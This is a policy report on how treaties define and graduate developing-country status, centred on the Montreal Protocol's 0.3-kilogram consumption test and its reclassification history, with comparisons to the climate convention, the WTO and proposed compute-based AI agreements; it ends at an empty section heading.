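# Eligibility and Graduation Criteria for Developing-Country Status in AI Agreements

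## Delayed obligations and the four parts of an eligibility rule

Developing-country status in an international agreement is a legal category that entitles a country to easier terms than other parties get, often including a grace period, which is extra time before an obligation binds. An agreement with such a category needs an eligibility rule to decide which countries belong in it and a way to handle graduation, the point at which a country loses or gives up the easier terms. Negotiators have often left gaps in how graduation works. South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states still count as developing countries under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, even though they are rich. The 1992 United Nations climate convention and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements, each use a different method to determine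 which countries qualify. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would have to borrow one of these methods or design a new one.

### Why some countries get more time

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so extra time is partly a bargaining tool. The original Montreal Protocol offered a ten-year delay to developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals, but the delay alone did not persuade China and India to join. Both expected to make and sell many more refrigerators, and that growth could have cancelled out much of what other countries cut. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay developing countries' agreed costs of compliance.

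Countries that did little to cause a problem also object, on grounds of fairness, to carrying the same burden on the same date as the countries that caused most of it. The parties to the climate convention accepted this argument in its preamble, which attributes the largest share of past and current emissions to developed countries.

Lack of capacity is another reason to delay obligations. A government cannot enforce a phase-out without a licensing system and customs officers who can tell one refrigerant from another, and its firms may lack the money for new equipment. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property gave developing members until 2000 to comply, and initially gave the poorest until 2006, because many of these countries still had to write patent laws and staff patent offices.

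These reasons do not all apply to the same countries. A small, rich state may have contributed almost nothing to a global problem yet have all the money and engineers it needs to comply. A large, poor state may have done little harm so far but be able to do a great deal later, which gives it bargaining power that a small, poor state lacks. An eligibility rule that suits one purpose can therefore look absurd when judged by another, and this causes much of the dispute over rich "developing" countries.

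In AI the mismatch would be wide. Advanced chips, data centres and AI capabilities are mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), so nearly every other country, including rich ones, could argue that it did little to create the risk. Far fewer could claim to lack capacity. On participation, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. They suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions where offers fail. If they are right, a grace period would be one inducement among several, and perhaps not the most valuable. A country with hardly any AI chips would probably prefer access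 to computing power to a later deadline for a limit it could not breach anyway.

### Later deadlines, lighter duties and money

Developing-country status can carry three benefits, which are often granted together: a grace period, a lighter final duty, and financial support. Suppose a treaty requires each party to cut its use of some chemical to a level *L* by the year *T*. A grace period of *g* years moves the date to *T* + *g* but does not change *L*. A lighter final duty raises *L* or removes the limit. Financial support changes who pays for the cut, but not the level or the date.

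The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries both later deadlines and funding. Every party must eventually phase out the older chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Kyoto Protocol, which the climate convention's parties adopted in 1997, instead set emission limits only for industrialised countries and gave no date by which other countries would have to accept limits.

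The difference matters most for graduation. A grace period runs out by itself. Developing countries had to end their use of CFCs by 2010, and since then a country's status has not affected its basic duty on CFCs, however rich it has become. The status still had value, because amendments that added new chemicals or tightened the controls on old ones gave the same group new delays. A lighter final duty lasts until somebody moves the country out of the group, so a weak graduation rule does far more damage there. Financial help depends on the contributors, who can stop funding a rich country without changing its deadlines.

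### Four choices in any eligibility rule

Whatever the benefit, the drafters of an eligibility rule have to settle four things:

- What the rule measures. It can be something close to the problem, such as consumption of a chemical, or something close to ability to pay, such as gross national income (GNI) per capita. Some rules measure nothing and rely on a list of names or on each country's own declaration. Where there is a number, a total catches large countries and a figure per person catches intensive users, which may be tiny.
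- Where the line lies. A fixed number is easy to apply but ages as economies and technologies change. A line that moves, for example with the world average, keeps its meaning better, though governments find it harder to plan around.
- Who decides. This can be the country itself, the other parties by vote or consensus, a secretariat that applies a formula, or an outside body such as the World Bank, whose income figures many organisations use.
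- When a country faces the test again. The answer may be every year, at set reviews, or never after it joins. The drafters also have to decide whether a country that crosses the line loses its treatment at once or after some years of notice.

A rule that looks strict on one of these points can still be loose because of another. If a numerical test is never repeated, the list of eligible countries stays fixed after the last count. An annual test achieves little if a country can decide whether to act on its own result.

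The Montreal Protocol's test is a developing country's yearly consumption of the main controlled substances per person, with the line set at 0.3 kilograms. The parties classify each country from its reported data, and the protocol provides for the test only until 1 January 1999. The climate convention uses no measure. Its negotiators listed the countries with stronger duties in Annex I, allowed changes to the list with the approval of the country concerned, and scheduled no further review after one due by the end of 1998. The WTO has neither a measure nor a line. Each member declares for itself whether it is developing (self-designation) and keeps the status until it gives it up.

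### What an AI agreement could oblige states to do

Most proposals for AI agreements regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals published since 2023. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. More training computation tends to produce more capable models, which may be more dangerous, so the total works as a rough first filter for which models deserve scrutiny. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the computation used to improve the model later and to run it.

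A second unit, the H100-equivalent, measures hardware, while FLOP measures the computation in a job. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Eight chips twice as fast as an H100, for example, count as sixteen H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues put the cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 has a rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would need about 20 years to perform the computation behind DeepSeek-R1.

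Using these units, negotiators could require states to report large computing clusters, track the sale of new chips, license large training runs or forbid those above a cap, or admit inspectors to data centres. Scholefield and colleagues recommend auditing developers' models, information security and management above a threshold, and empowering a network of national AI safety institutes to pause development if the risk is unacceptable. A much stricter draft by Scher and colleagues forbids the largest training runs, requires approval and monitoring for a middle band, and bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. The draft also restricts some AI research, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation.

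A grace period would suit inspection and reporting duties better than a cap on training. Inspections and reporting systems need trained staff, and a poor country could reasonably ask for time or money to build them up. But Scher and colleagues argue that a halt on training must extend to all countries. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would work only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. An exempt country with enough chips, or one willing to host a foreign company's chips, would be the obvious place to continue training.

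The ozone regime could tolerate late compliance by small users because each extra tonne of CFCs did only a little extra damage. But if one dangerous AI model could cause a catastrophe, exempting even one country may be enough to allow it. This reasoning depends on how Scher and colleagues see the risk. A negotiator more worried about gradual harms, such as fraud or biased decisions, would have less reason to refuse a delay. Even a delay on reporting would weaken the agreement, though, because inspectors cannot enforce a cap on clusters that nobody has declared.

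### AI agreements as of December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no binding AI agreement in force sorts countries by development status. No binding agreement in force requires states to report computing clusters or cap training runs, either.

The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation of 46 states, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*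 entry listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May.

The convention has no separate class for developing countries. Uruguay, Moldova and Georgia signed the same text as the United States and Japan. Duties under the convention can vary with the severity and likelihood of harm. Each party also chooses how to cover private companies. The EU and Norway declared that they would apply the convention's obligations to these companies, while Ukraine declared that it would take other measures.

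A harder case is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which members signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that the agreement is legally binding and covers AI alongside payments, data flows and cybersecurity. It enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, acknowledged that members differ widely in infrastructure and regulation, and said that countries that are ready can start on a given initiative and others can join later. This approach sorts countries by readiness for each initiative, and each government judges its own readiness.

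Some members may still get more than that. During the talks, JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, predicted uneven implementation with significant exemptions because of the gap between Singapore and members such as Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. ASEAN's tariff agreements gave those three and Vietnam later deadlines, and the digital agreement may well do the same.

China's initiative sets up an organisation rather than limits on AI development. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Cuba among the founding members. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The organisation's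 main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), mentions cooperation and shared benefits but no limits on AI development and no groups of countries.

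The United States and China, which have most of the computing power, have only political understandings with each other on AI. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, but Chatham House judges that the process cannot impose binding constraints on either country.

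Negotiators would have to look to trade for a working model of delay in digital rules. A group of WTO members has negotiated an Agreement on Electronic Commerce. Its preamble, in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, recognises the special needs of developing and especially least-developed parties. Article 20 offers eligible parties implementation periods, technical assistance and capacity building. The agreement's backers encourage eligible countries that can already comply to make a binding commitment not to use these flexibilities, so graduation is each country's choice.

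## The Montreal Protocol's test of 0.3 kilograms per person

The Montreal Protocol's test has two parts. The Secretariat divides the tonnages a government reports by the country's population and checks whether the result is above or below 0.3 kilograms. This result only matters if the other parties already accept the country as "developing", a word they have never defined.

### What Article 5 requires and gives

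Paragraph 1 of *Article 5*, as currently published by the United Nations Environment Programme, allows a party to delay its compliance by ten years if it is a developing country and its annual calculated level of consumption of Annex A substances is less than 0.3 kilograms per person. Annex A, the protocol's original list of chemicals, covers five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds common in fire extinguishers. Parties that meet both conditions are called Article 5 parties. All others, including developing countries with consumption at or above the limit, are non-Article 5 parties.

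The calculated level of consumption is production plus imports minus exports, weighted for harm. To get it, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) explains, a government multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential and adds up the results. This potential compares the ozone that a kilogram of the chemical destroys with the damage from a kilogram of CFC-11. In symbols, a country with population *N* passes if

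*C* / *N* < 0.3 kg, where *C* = Σ *w*(*P* + *M* − *X*)

and *w* is the weight of each chemical, *P* its production, *M* its imports and *X* its exports. Scientists advising the negotiators in April 1987 recommended weights of 1 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113, 3 for halon 1211 and 10 for halon 1301, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987).

Two rules for calculating consumption affect which countries pass the test. Only bulk chemicals count, so the CFCs inside an imported refrigerator do not add to the importing country's total. A country that imports its appliances therefore uses more CFCs than its total shows. Since 1993, countries also cannot subtract exports to states outside the protocol, so a producer cannot lower its total by selling to them.

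A country can pass the test on the day the protocol enters into force for it, or at any later time until 1 January 1999. The 1987 text set the window at ten years from the protocol's own entry into force, which gives the same date. A country that starts above the limit can qualify by cutting its use by that date. A state that joins after 1999 can still qualify if it is below the limit on the day the protocol enters into force for it.

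Paragraph 1 grants the delay so that a country can meet its "basic domestic needs". UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988) records that most of the experts who discussed this phrase that year took it to rule out expanding production to supply other countries, but that some delegates wanted a wider reading that included developing countries' trade.

Developing countries' ten-year delay became fourteen years for CFCs. Article 5 ties the delay to the schedule that the parties adopted in London in June 1990, under which CFC use would end in 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties moved the richer countries' end date from 2000 to 1 January 1996 but left the developing countries' date at 2010.

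A later deadline does little for a country that makes no CFCs if its suppliers have shut down. The Copenhagen text therefore let producers elsewhere keep making up to 15% of their 1986 output after 1996 to cover Article 5 parties' basic domestic needs. An Article 5 party that still cannot get enough can ask the other parties to act. It can also notify them that it cannot meet its obligations because the promised money or technology has not arrived. After it gives that notice, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until the next meeting of the parties decides what to do.

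### The ceiling and the baseline

A country that passes the test must still limit its use during the ten-year period. Under paragraph 2, an Article 5 party may not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person of Annex A substances in any year, the same threshold it met to qualify. The limit is 0.2 kilograms per person for Annex B, a later list containing other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.

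A country of three million people would have a limit of 3,000,000 × 0.3 kg, or 900 weighted tonnes a year. If it neither makes nor exports any of the chemicals, and imports 700 tonnes of CFC-12, 100 tonnes of CFC-113 and 10 tonnes of halon 1301, its calculated level is 700 + 80 + 100 = 880 tonnes. That is about 0.293 kilograms per person, which is below the limit. Three more tonnes of halon 1301 would add 30 weighted tonnes and put it over. If the population grows to 3.3 million, the limit rises to 990 tonnes, so the test is looser for countries with fast-growing populations.

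Once the delay ends, the country has to cut its consumption from a baseline set by paragraph 3. For Annex A, the baseline is the country's average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. Suppose the country had already given up halons and used 600, 700 and 800 weighted tonnes of CFCs in those three years. Its average of 700 tonnes is below the per-person limit of 900, so its baseline is 700. Under the delayed London schedule, it could use 700 tonnes a year from mid-1999, 350 from 2005, 105 from 2007 and none from 2010. If its average had been 1,000 tonnes, its baseline would have been 900.

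A weakness of setting a baseline in future years is that countries can raise it by consuming more in those years. Governments knew of the 1995–97 period long before it began, and every extra tonne in the average was an extra tonne allowed until 2005. The country in the example could have added 200 tonnes to its baseline by consuming at its ceiling for all three years, but no more, because the figure of 0.3 kilograms per person also capped the baseline.

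The parties dropped the limits per person for chemicals that they regulated later:

| Chemicals | Yearly ceiling per person | Baseline for an Article 5 party's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Annex A: main CFCs and halons | 0.3 kg | Average of 1995–97, or 0.3 kg per person if lower |
| Annex B: other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | 0.2 kg | Average of 1998–2000, or 0.2 kg per person if lower |
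| Methyl bromide, a fumigant | None | Average of 1995–98 |
| HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs | None | Average of 2009–10 |
| HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate | None | Average of 2020–22 (for some parties 2024–26), plus 65% of the HCFC baseline |

Each of these later schedules applies to any party "operating under paragraph 1", without a new test. A country that qualified on its CFC figures in the early 1990s therefore also gets the later dates for HFCs. Its HFC cuts run until 2045, or until 2047 if the parties have put it on the slower of two schedules.

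### How negotiators arrived at 0.3

The 0.3-kilogram figure appeared late in the drafting, and earlier drafts contain lower figures. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) lists several proposals for developing countries that negotiators had before them in Vienna in February 1987. One exempted developing countries from any ceiling. Another let a developing country that made no CFCs start producing them, up to the amount it had consumed in 1986. Two others used world average consumption per person as the benchmark. One of these let developing countries increase their consumption to the average, and the other let any country at or below the average skip the first round of cuts. The group could not judge between these options because nobody had worked out how much of the chemicals developing countries would need.

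By the end of April the benchmark had become a fixed number. A small group on developing countries met once, on 30 April in Geneva, to consider a Canadian proposal for an article on "low consuming countries". The resulting text exempted signatories that had used less than either 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms per person in 1986, for either five or ten years. Some experts also suggested considering a level above which no exemption would be possible, similar to the ceiling now in paragraph 2.

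Both pairs of numbers were still undecided in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July. Its lawyers warned that substantive work on the article was unfinished and asked that it take priority in Montreal. Governments adopted the protocol there on 16 September, with a threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person and a ten-year delay.

Neither the spring reports nor the July draft gives a reason for 0.3, which is 50 percent higher than the larger of the two figures then under discussion. It was probably a political bargain in which developing countries got a higher threshold, among other things, in return for accepting any ceiling, though this is a guess based only on the number having changed in the last two months.

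The *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) estimated that the world consumed about 1,140,000 tonnes of the controlled CFCs and halons in 1986. With just under five billion people in the world, that was about 0.23 kilograms per person, before weighting. The 0.2 kilograms in the drafts was close to the world average that some delegations had wanted in February, and the final limit of 0.3 kilograms was about 30% above that average.

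Typical countries were far from the 0.3-kilogram threshold. Argentina's delegate told the April meeting that industrialised countries were responsible for more than 80% of the pollution. If they also accounted for 80% of consumption, then as a rough estimate their 1.1 billion or so people used about 0.8 kilograms each in 1986, almost three times the threshold. The 3.8 billion people elsewhere used about 0.06 kilograms each, a fifth of the threshold. There were exceptions to these averages, and in September 1993 the Secretariat still counted nine developing-country parties outside the group, among them South Korea, Singapore and four Gulf states.

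The 0.3-kilogram entry test excluded very few developing countries, but it was dangerously loose as a ceiling. If 3.8 billion people had each reached 0.3 kilograms, developing countries alone would have used about 1,140,000 tonnes a year, as much as the whole world had used in 1986. The protocol relied on most of these countries staying below that level until their own cuts began. The richer parties later made this much more likely by paying for substitutes through the Multilateral Fund.

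### A list from the Group of 77

Under the July draft, any party below the consumption threshold would have qualified, whether or not it was a developing country, so nobody would have needed a list of developing countries. The Montreal text added the word "developing" without defining it, and officials had to deal with the consequences within months.

A working group of legal and technical experts took up the question in Nairobi in March 1988. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988) describes a confused discussion. The secretariat had brought several lists of developing countries, each drawn up for another purpose, and the lists differed. Five countries appeared on only one list, and two members of the European Economic Community appeared on two. One expert proposed dropping the term "developing country", since it had no generally accepted definition, and relying on the limit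 of 0.3 kilograms alone, which would have restored the July version of the rule. Several others objected that Article 5 clearly contained two separate criteria, so using only one would conflict with the protocol's purpose. Another thought the question was outside the group's mandate.

Some of the experts wanted to leave the list to the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, and this is largely what happened. In September 1988, UNEP's executive director proposed the bloc's membership as a starting point, and the secretariat worked from a list that the bloc chairman's office had sent by telex. In The Hague that October, the experts added Albania, China, Mongolia and Namibia, which were not members.

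The list was meant to be provisional. UNEP reported that the parties would use it temporarily and should later revise it "based on economic criteria". The experts' legal group also wanted a review mechanism. When the executive director submitted the list to the parties in March 1989, his report again called for a review in light of economic criteria and consumption per person.

The parties adopted the list at their first meeting, in Helsinki, on 5 May 1989. *Decision I/12E* (1989), as reproduced in the environmental law database Ecolex, names the countries that "shall be considered developing countries for the purposes of the Protocol". It does not define "developing country", set an economic criterion or give a date for a review. The list's 130 names include Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and South Korea, as well as Chad, Nepal and Mozambique. Romania and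 Yugoslavia, which belonged to the Group of 77, are also on it.

Using the Group of 77's membership list was quick and spared the parties from judging each other's economies in the treaty's first year. A generous list may also have seemed harmless, because the consumption test would remove any listed country that used a lot of CFCs. But membership of the Group of 77 reflects a government's diplomatic choices at least as much as its income, so the list did not separate rich members from poor ones. Once the list was no longer labelled interim, nothing in the decision required anyone to review it.

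### Admission case by case

Turkey was the first country to ask to join the list. The parties agreed at their third meeting, in June 1991, noting that the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) all classified Turkey as developing. In the same decision, UNEP's *Decision III/5*, they chose to consider further requests individually for the time being, but asked a working group to "study and fully define the criteria" for future applications and to report within two years.

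The working group recommended in 1992 that the parties adopt no criteria. In UNEP's *Decision IV/7*, the parties noted this recommendation and the advice to keep considering applications one at a time. The decision gives no reason. The reason may be that any economic standard strict enough to be useful for newcomers would have raised the question of why Singapore or Kuwait did not have to meet it. The later decisions in UNEP's *Definitions and classification*, an index of the parties' rulings on Article 5 status, deal with single countries, reported data or consumption limits. None adopts the economic criteria that the experts had asked for in The Hague.

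The index includes applications from Georgia in 1996, Moldova and South Africa in 1997, Kyrgyzstan in 2000, Armenia in 2002 and Turkmenistan in 2004. Five of the six are former Soviet republics, which were not yet independent when the parties adopted the list.

South Africa's case shows best what the parties looked at when they had no criteria. It was not on the 1989 list. By 1997 it had met all its obligations as a non-Article 5 party, so it had little use for a longer deadline on CFCs. UNEP's *Decision IX/27* gives five grounds for accepting it as a developing country:

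- UNDP and the OECD classified it as developing.
- It counted as developing in every other environmental agreement it had joined that made the distinction.
- Its consumption of Annex A substances had been below 0.3 kilograms per person when it acceded.
- It had complied fully so far, and it promised not to go back to making or using chemicals it had already phased out.
- It promised not to ask the Multilateral Fund for help with commitments that developed countries had undertaken before the 1997 meeting.

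Only the consumption figure comes from Article 5. The parties relied on other organisations and treaties to judge South Africa's development, as they had with Turkey. In effect they let outside bodies decide, but did not commit to following them next time. The two promises went further than anything the Helsinki list had asked of its 130 countries. South Africa gave up the extra time to phase out CFCs and the money to replace them, which were most of what the status normally brought.

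South Africa kept easier terms for future controls, but it was less clear how much money it could claim for them. On a strict reading, the promise about the fund also covered HCFCs, because developed countries had accepted limits on them in 1992. The parties had to return to the matter in 2007, with a separate decision on South Africa's eligibility for assistance.

Deciding case by case let the parties fit the terms to the applicant, whereas a formula would have given South Africa either everything or nothing. But countries were treated unequally, since their terms depended on whether they had been on the bloc's list in 1989 or had to apply later.

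### Classification from reported data

The Secretariat classified countries already on the list using figures the countries reported themselves. A new party had three months to report its production and consumption for the base year, 1986, and then had to report each year's data by the end of the following September. UNEP's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993), a note the Secretariat wrote when the system was having problems, describes the process. Even when reports arrived on time, the Secretariat might not learn of a change in a country's consumption until nine months after the year had ended.

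Many reports were late or incomplete. In 1990 the parties had told the Secretariat to publish two lists, one of developing countries whose complete data showed that they qualified and one of those that appeared to qualify on incomplete or estimated data. The same decision stated that no party was eligible until it had submitted complete data showing consumption below 0.3 kilograms per person. But in practice the Secretariat temporarily classified countries as Article 5 parties on the basis of partial reports or information from other sources, and the Multilateral Fund considered their projects. If the information from other sources indicated high consumption, the Secretariat classified the country as outside the group until it reported.

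A developing country outside the group lost the ten-year delay and had to pay into the Multilateral Fund instead of drawing on it. Governments supplied their own figures, and therefore had good reason to care whether those figures fell above or below 0.3 kilograms per person.

In June 1991 the Secretariat told the third meeting of the parties that five developing countries (Bahrain, Jordan, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were above the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, based on the data they had submitted. Jordan protested that its earlier figures were wrong. The parties gave it time to correct them, and the Secretariat classified it as an Article 5 party on the revised data. The other four did not dispute their classification, and the meeting put them on the list of contributors.

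Jordan may well have been right about its figures. Customs records of chemical imports were poor in many countries, and the reporting system was only a few years old. But a country close to the limit can choose its status if it can revise its data after seeing the result. UNEP explained in the 1993 note that the Secretariat accepted corrections for the sake of accuracy but thought no country should gain a financial or other advantage from being reclassified because of them. The Secretariat suggested treating Jordan as "the last exception".

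The parties adopted a somewhat softer rule at their sixth meeting, in October 1994. Under paragraph 3 of UNEP's *Decision VI/5*, a party may correct its data for a given year, with a note explaining the change, but the correction cannot change the party's classification for that year.

Paragraph 1 of the decision put time limits on temporary status. The Secretariat could still classify countries without complete data, but a country could count as an Article 5 party on this basis for only two years from the date of the decision. It could get an extension of up to two more years if it had asked for help from the fund's Executive Committee and from the Implementation Committee, which handles compliance. A country also had to report its base-year data within a year of the Executive Committee approving its national programme and the support for its ozone office. If it missed that deadline, it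 lost its temporary status unless a meeting of the parties decided otherwise.

Under paragraph 2, the Executive Committee would consider projects from countries with temporary status and keep funding any it had approved, even if later data showed that the country was above the 0.3-kilogram limit. It would approve nothing new while the country was outside the group. This protected factories in the middle of converting from CFCs. It also gave governments with doubtful figures a reason to get projects approved before they reported, but the time limits in paragraph 1 left them little time to do so.

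The remaining paragraphs cover contributions and leftover grace periods for countries that joined the group after the Secretariat first placed them outside it. Countries could still join because the rule on corrections applied only to the year whose data had changed. A country that failed on its 1991 figures could not qualify for that year by revising them, but it could qualify on a later year's consumption until 1 January 1999.

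## Why South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states stayed in the developing-country group

Several rich countries that have developing-country treatment under the Montreal Protocol today did not have it at first. In September 1993, nine countries on the parties' list of developing countries were outside the Article 5 group because the Secretariat put their consumption above the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person. They were Bahrain, Brunei, Cyprus, Kuwait, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They had the same deadlines as Germany or the United States and owed money to the Multilateral Fund, but all nine later entered the group.

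Qatar and Oman, the other two Gulf states, were not among the nine because they had not yet joined the protocol. Qatar joined in 1996 and Oman in 1999.

### The evidence against the nine

South Korea, Singapore and Cyprus were outside the group by their own figures. In its September 1993 note on reclassification, UNEP reported that their data so far showed consumption above the limit. Singapore's data were not recent, since it was one of 28 parties that reported nothing for 1991, according to UNEP's data report for the 1993 meeting.

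For Brunei, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the Secretariat had no data and relied on what the note calls its own information, which the note does not describe. The note is inconsistent about the UAE, because an earlier paragraph lists it among countries that the Secretariat classified in 1991 using data they had submitted. The UAE may have submitted data for the base year, 1986, but none afterwards.

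Bahrain and Malta were outside the group only because they submitted the necessary data late. Bahrain's first report, in November 1990, put it above the limit. In February 1993, Bahrain corrected its base-year data and added figures for 1991, which put it below the limit. Malta submitted four years of data in March 1993, which showed that it had qualified in both 1991 and 1992.

The parties dealt with most of these cases in Bangkok in November 1993. UNEP's *Decision V/4* moved Malta and Bahrain into the group, effective from 1991. It also named six countries as consuming more than 0.3 kilograms per person: Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Two months earlier, the Secretariat had reported having no data for three of the six. The decision did not mention Brunei.

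It also provided that the six would be reclassified if new data warranted it. After that, a country in this position needed only a year of low consumption and a report proving it. It did not have to show that it was still poor or needed more time.

### How the strict timetable led to the lenient one

The strict timetable was itself going to produce low consumption, because it required countries outside the group to stop using halons by 1 January 1994, and CFCs and the Annex B chemicals by 1 January 1996. The Secretariat's September note pointed out that the nine might therefore soon fall below the limit. Each could then claim the later deadlines, because the test stayed open until 1999.

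Suppose a developing country of ten million people uses 5,000 weighted tonnes a year, or 0.5 kilograms per person. It is outside the group, so it starts cutting. Once it has halved its use to 2,500 tonnes, or 0.25 kilograms per person, it qualifies for the group. Its ceiling is now 3,000 tonnes, so it may increase its use by a fifth. If it had stayed outside the group, it would have had to cut its use to zero.

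This loop was mostly a by-product of later amendments. The 1987 protocol required countries outside the group only to halve their CFC use, starting in mid-1998. A country that used 0.8 kilograms of CFCs per person would still have used about 0.4 after halving, too much to qualify. When the parties replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 1996, they did not change the threshold or the closing date in Article 5. Any developing country that followed the strict timetable was then certain to qualify three years before the closing date.

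By late 1993 some of these countries were already cutting their use quickly. Lambert Kuijpers, a co-chair of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises the parties, told the Bangkok meeting that most developed countries had cut their use by more than 50%, and some by as much as 80%. Some developing countries outside the group had matched or beaten those rates, as UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) records.

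At a working group in Nairobi the following July, one delegate said that his country had fallen below 0.3 kilograms per person in 1993 and so no longer owed the fund anything. UNEP's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1994) does not name the country. Of the seven countries still outside the group, only Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and South Korea sent delegates, so his country was almost certainly one of those four.

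The Secretariat asked scientists what would happen to the ozone layer if all nine stopped just below the limit and used their extra time. Michael Prather, an American atmospheric scientist, did the calculation, and UNEP circulated it in November 1993. The nine would add about half a per cent to the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. Their share would be close to zero in 1994, when Prather expected the total to peak, and largest in 2005, at 0.78%.

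So the extra pollution would be small and come while the total was already falling. South Korea would account for most of it. With about 44 million people, it had a ceiling of roughly 13,000 weighted tonnes a year, a little over 1% of what the world used in 1986. Singapore's ceiling was about 1,000 tonnes. On environmental grounds alone, the parties could have let all nine in without much argument.

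### The money at stake

The cost was a much bigger concern. Once in the group, the nine countries could ask the Multilateral Fund for money, and the fund's staff estimated that ending their consumption would cost about $450 million. Closing South Korea's CFC factories would cost another $186 million.

Those two sums come to $636 million. The fund's entire budget was $240 million for 1991–93 and $510 million for 1994–96, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The nine would not have claimed everything within three years, since their deadlines would have stretched to 2010. Even so, these few fairly prosperous countries could have claimed more in total than the 1994–96 budget for the whole developing world.

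The fund would also lose them as contributors, though this mattered less. Together the nine were responsible for about 2.6% of contributions, or roughly $12 million of the $455 million in new money that the parties approved for 1994–96. Most of them had not paid anyway:

| Country | Share of all contributions | Due for 1991–93 | Paid by September 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1.10% | $756,928 | Nothing |
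| South Korea | 0.80% | $919,330 | Nothing |
| Kuwait | 0.29% | $286,549 | Nothing |
| UAE | 0.24% | $559,999 | Nothing |
| Singapore | 0.14% | $321,897 | $252,897 |
| Bahrain | 0.034% | $69,428 | Nothing |
| Brunei | 0.034% | $14,127 | Nothing |
| Cyprus | 0.023% | $26,647 | Nothing |
| Malta | 0.010% | $28,052 | All of it |

About $2.7 million of the $3 million due was unpaid. Some governments may have been waiting to see whether they would be reclassified. The process encouraged delay because the parties set contributions up to three years ahead, while a country's status depended on yearly data that arrived months late. A country could therefore be billed for a year in which it later proved to have been an Article 5 party.

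Bahrain and Malta were both in that position. The Secretariat thought that if they had reported their 1991 data by the 30 September 1992 deadline, the meeting that November might not have charged them for 1993. Malta had paid, but Bahrain had not. The Secretariat saw no practical way to bill other countries for past years, so the fund would lose any contribution that the parties cancelled or refunded, and the remaining contributors would have to make up the loss later.

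### The argument over what newcomers should get

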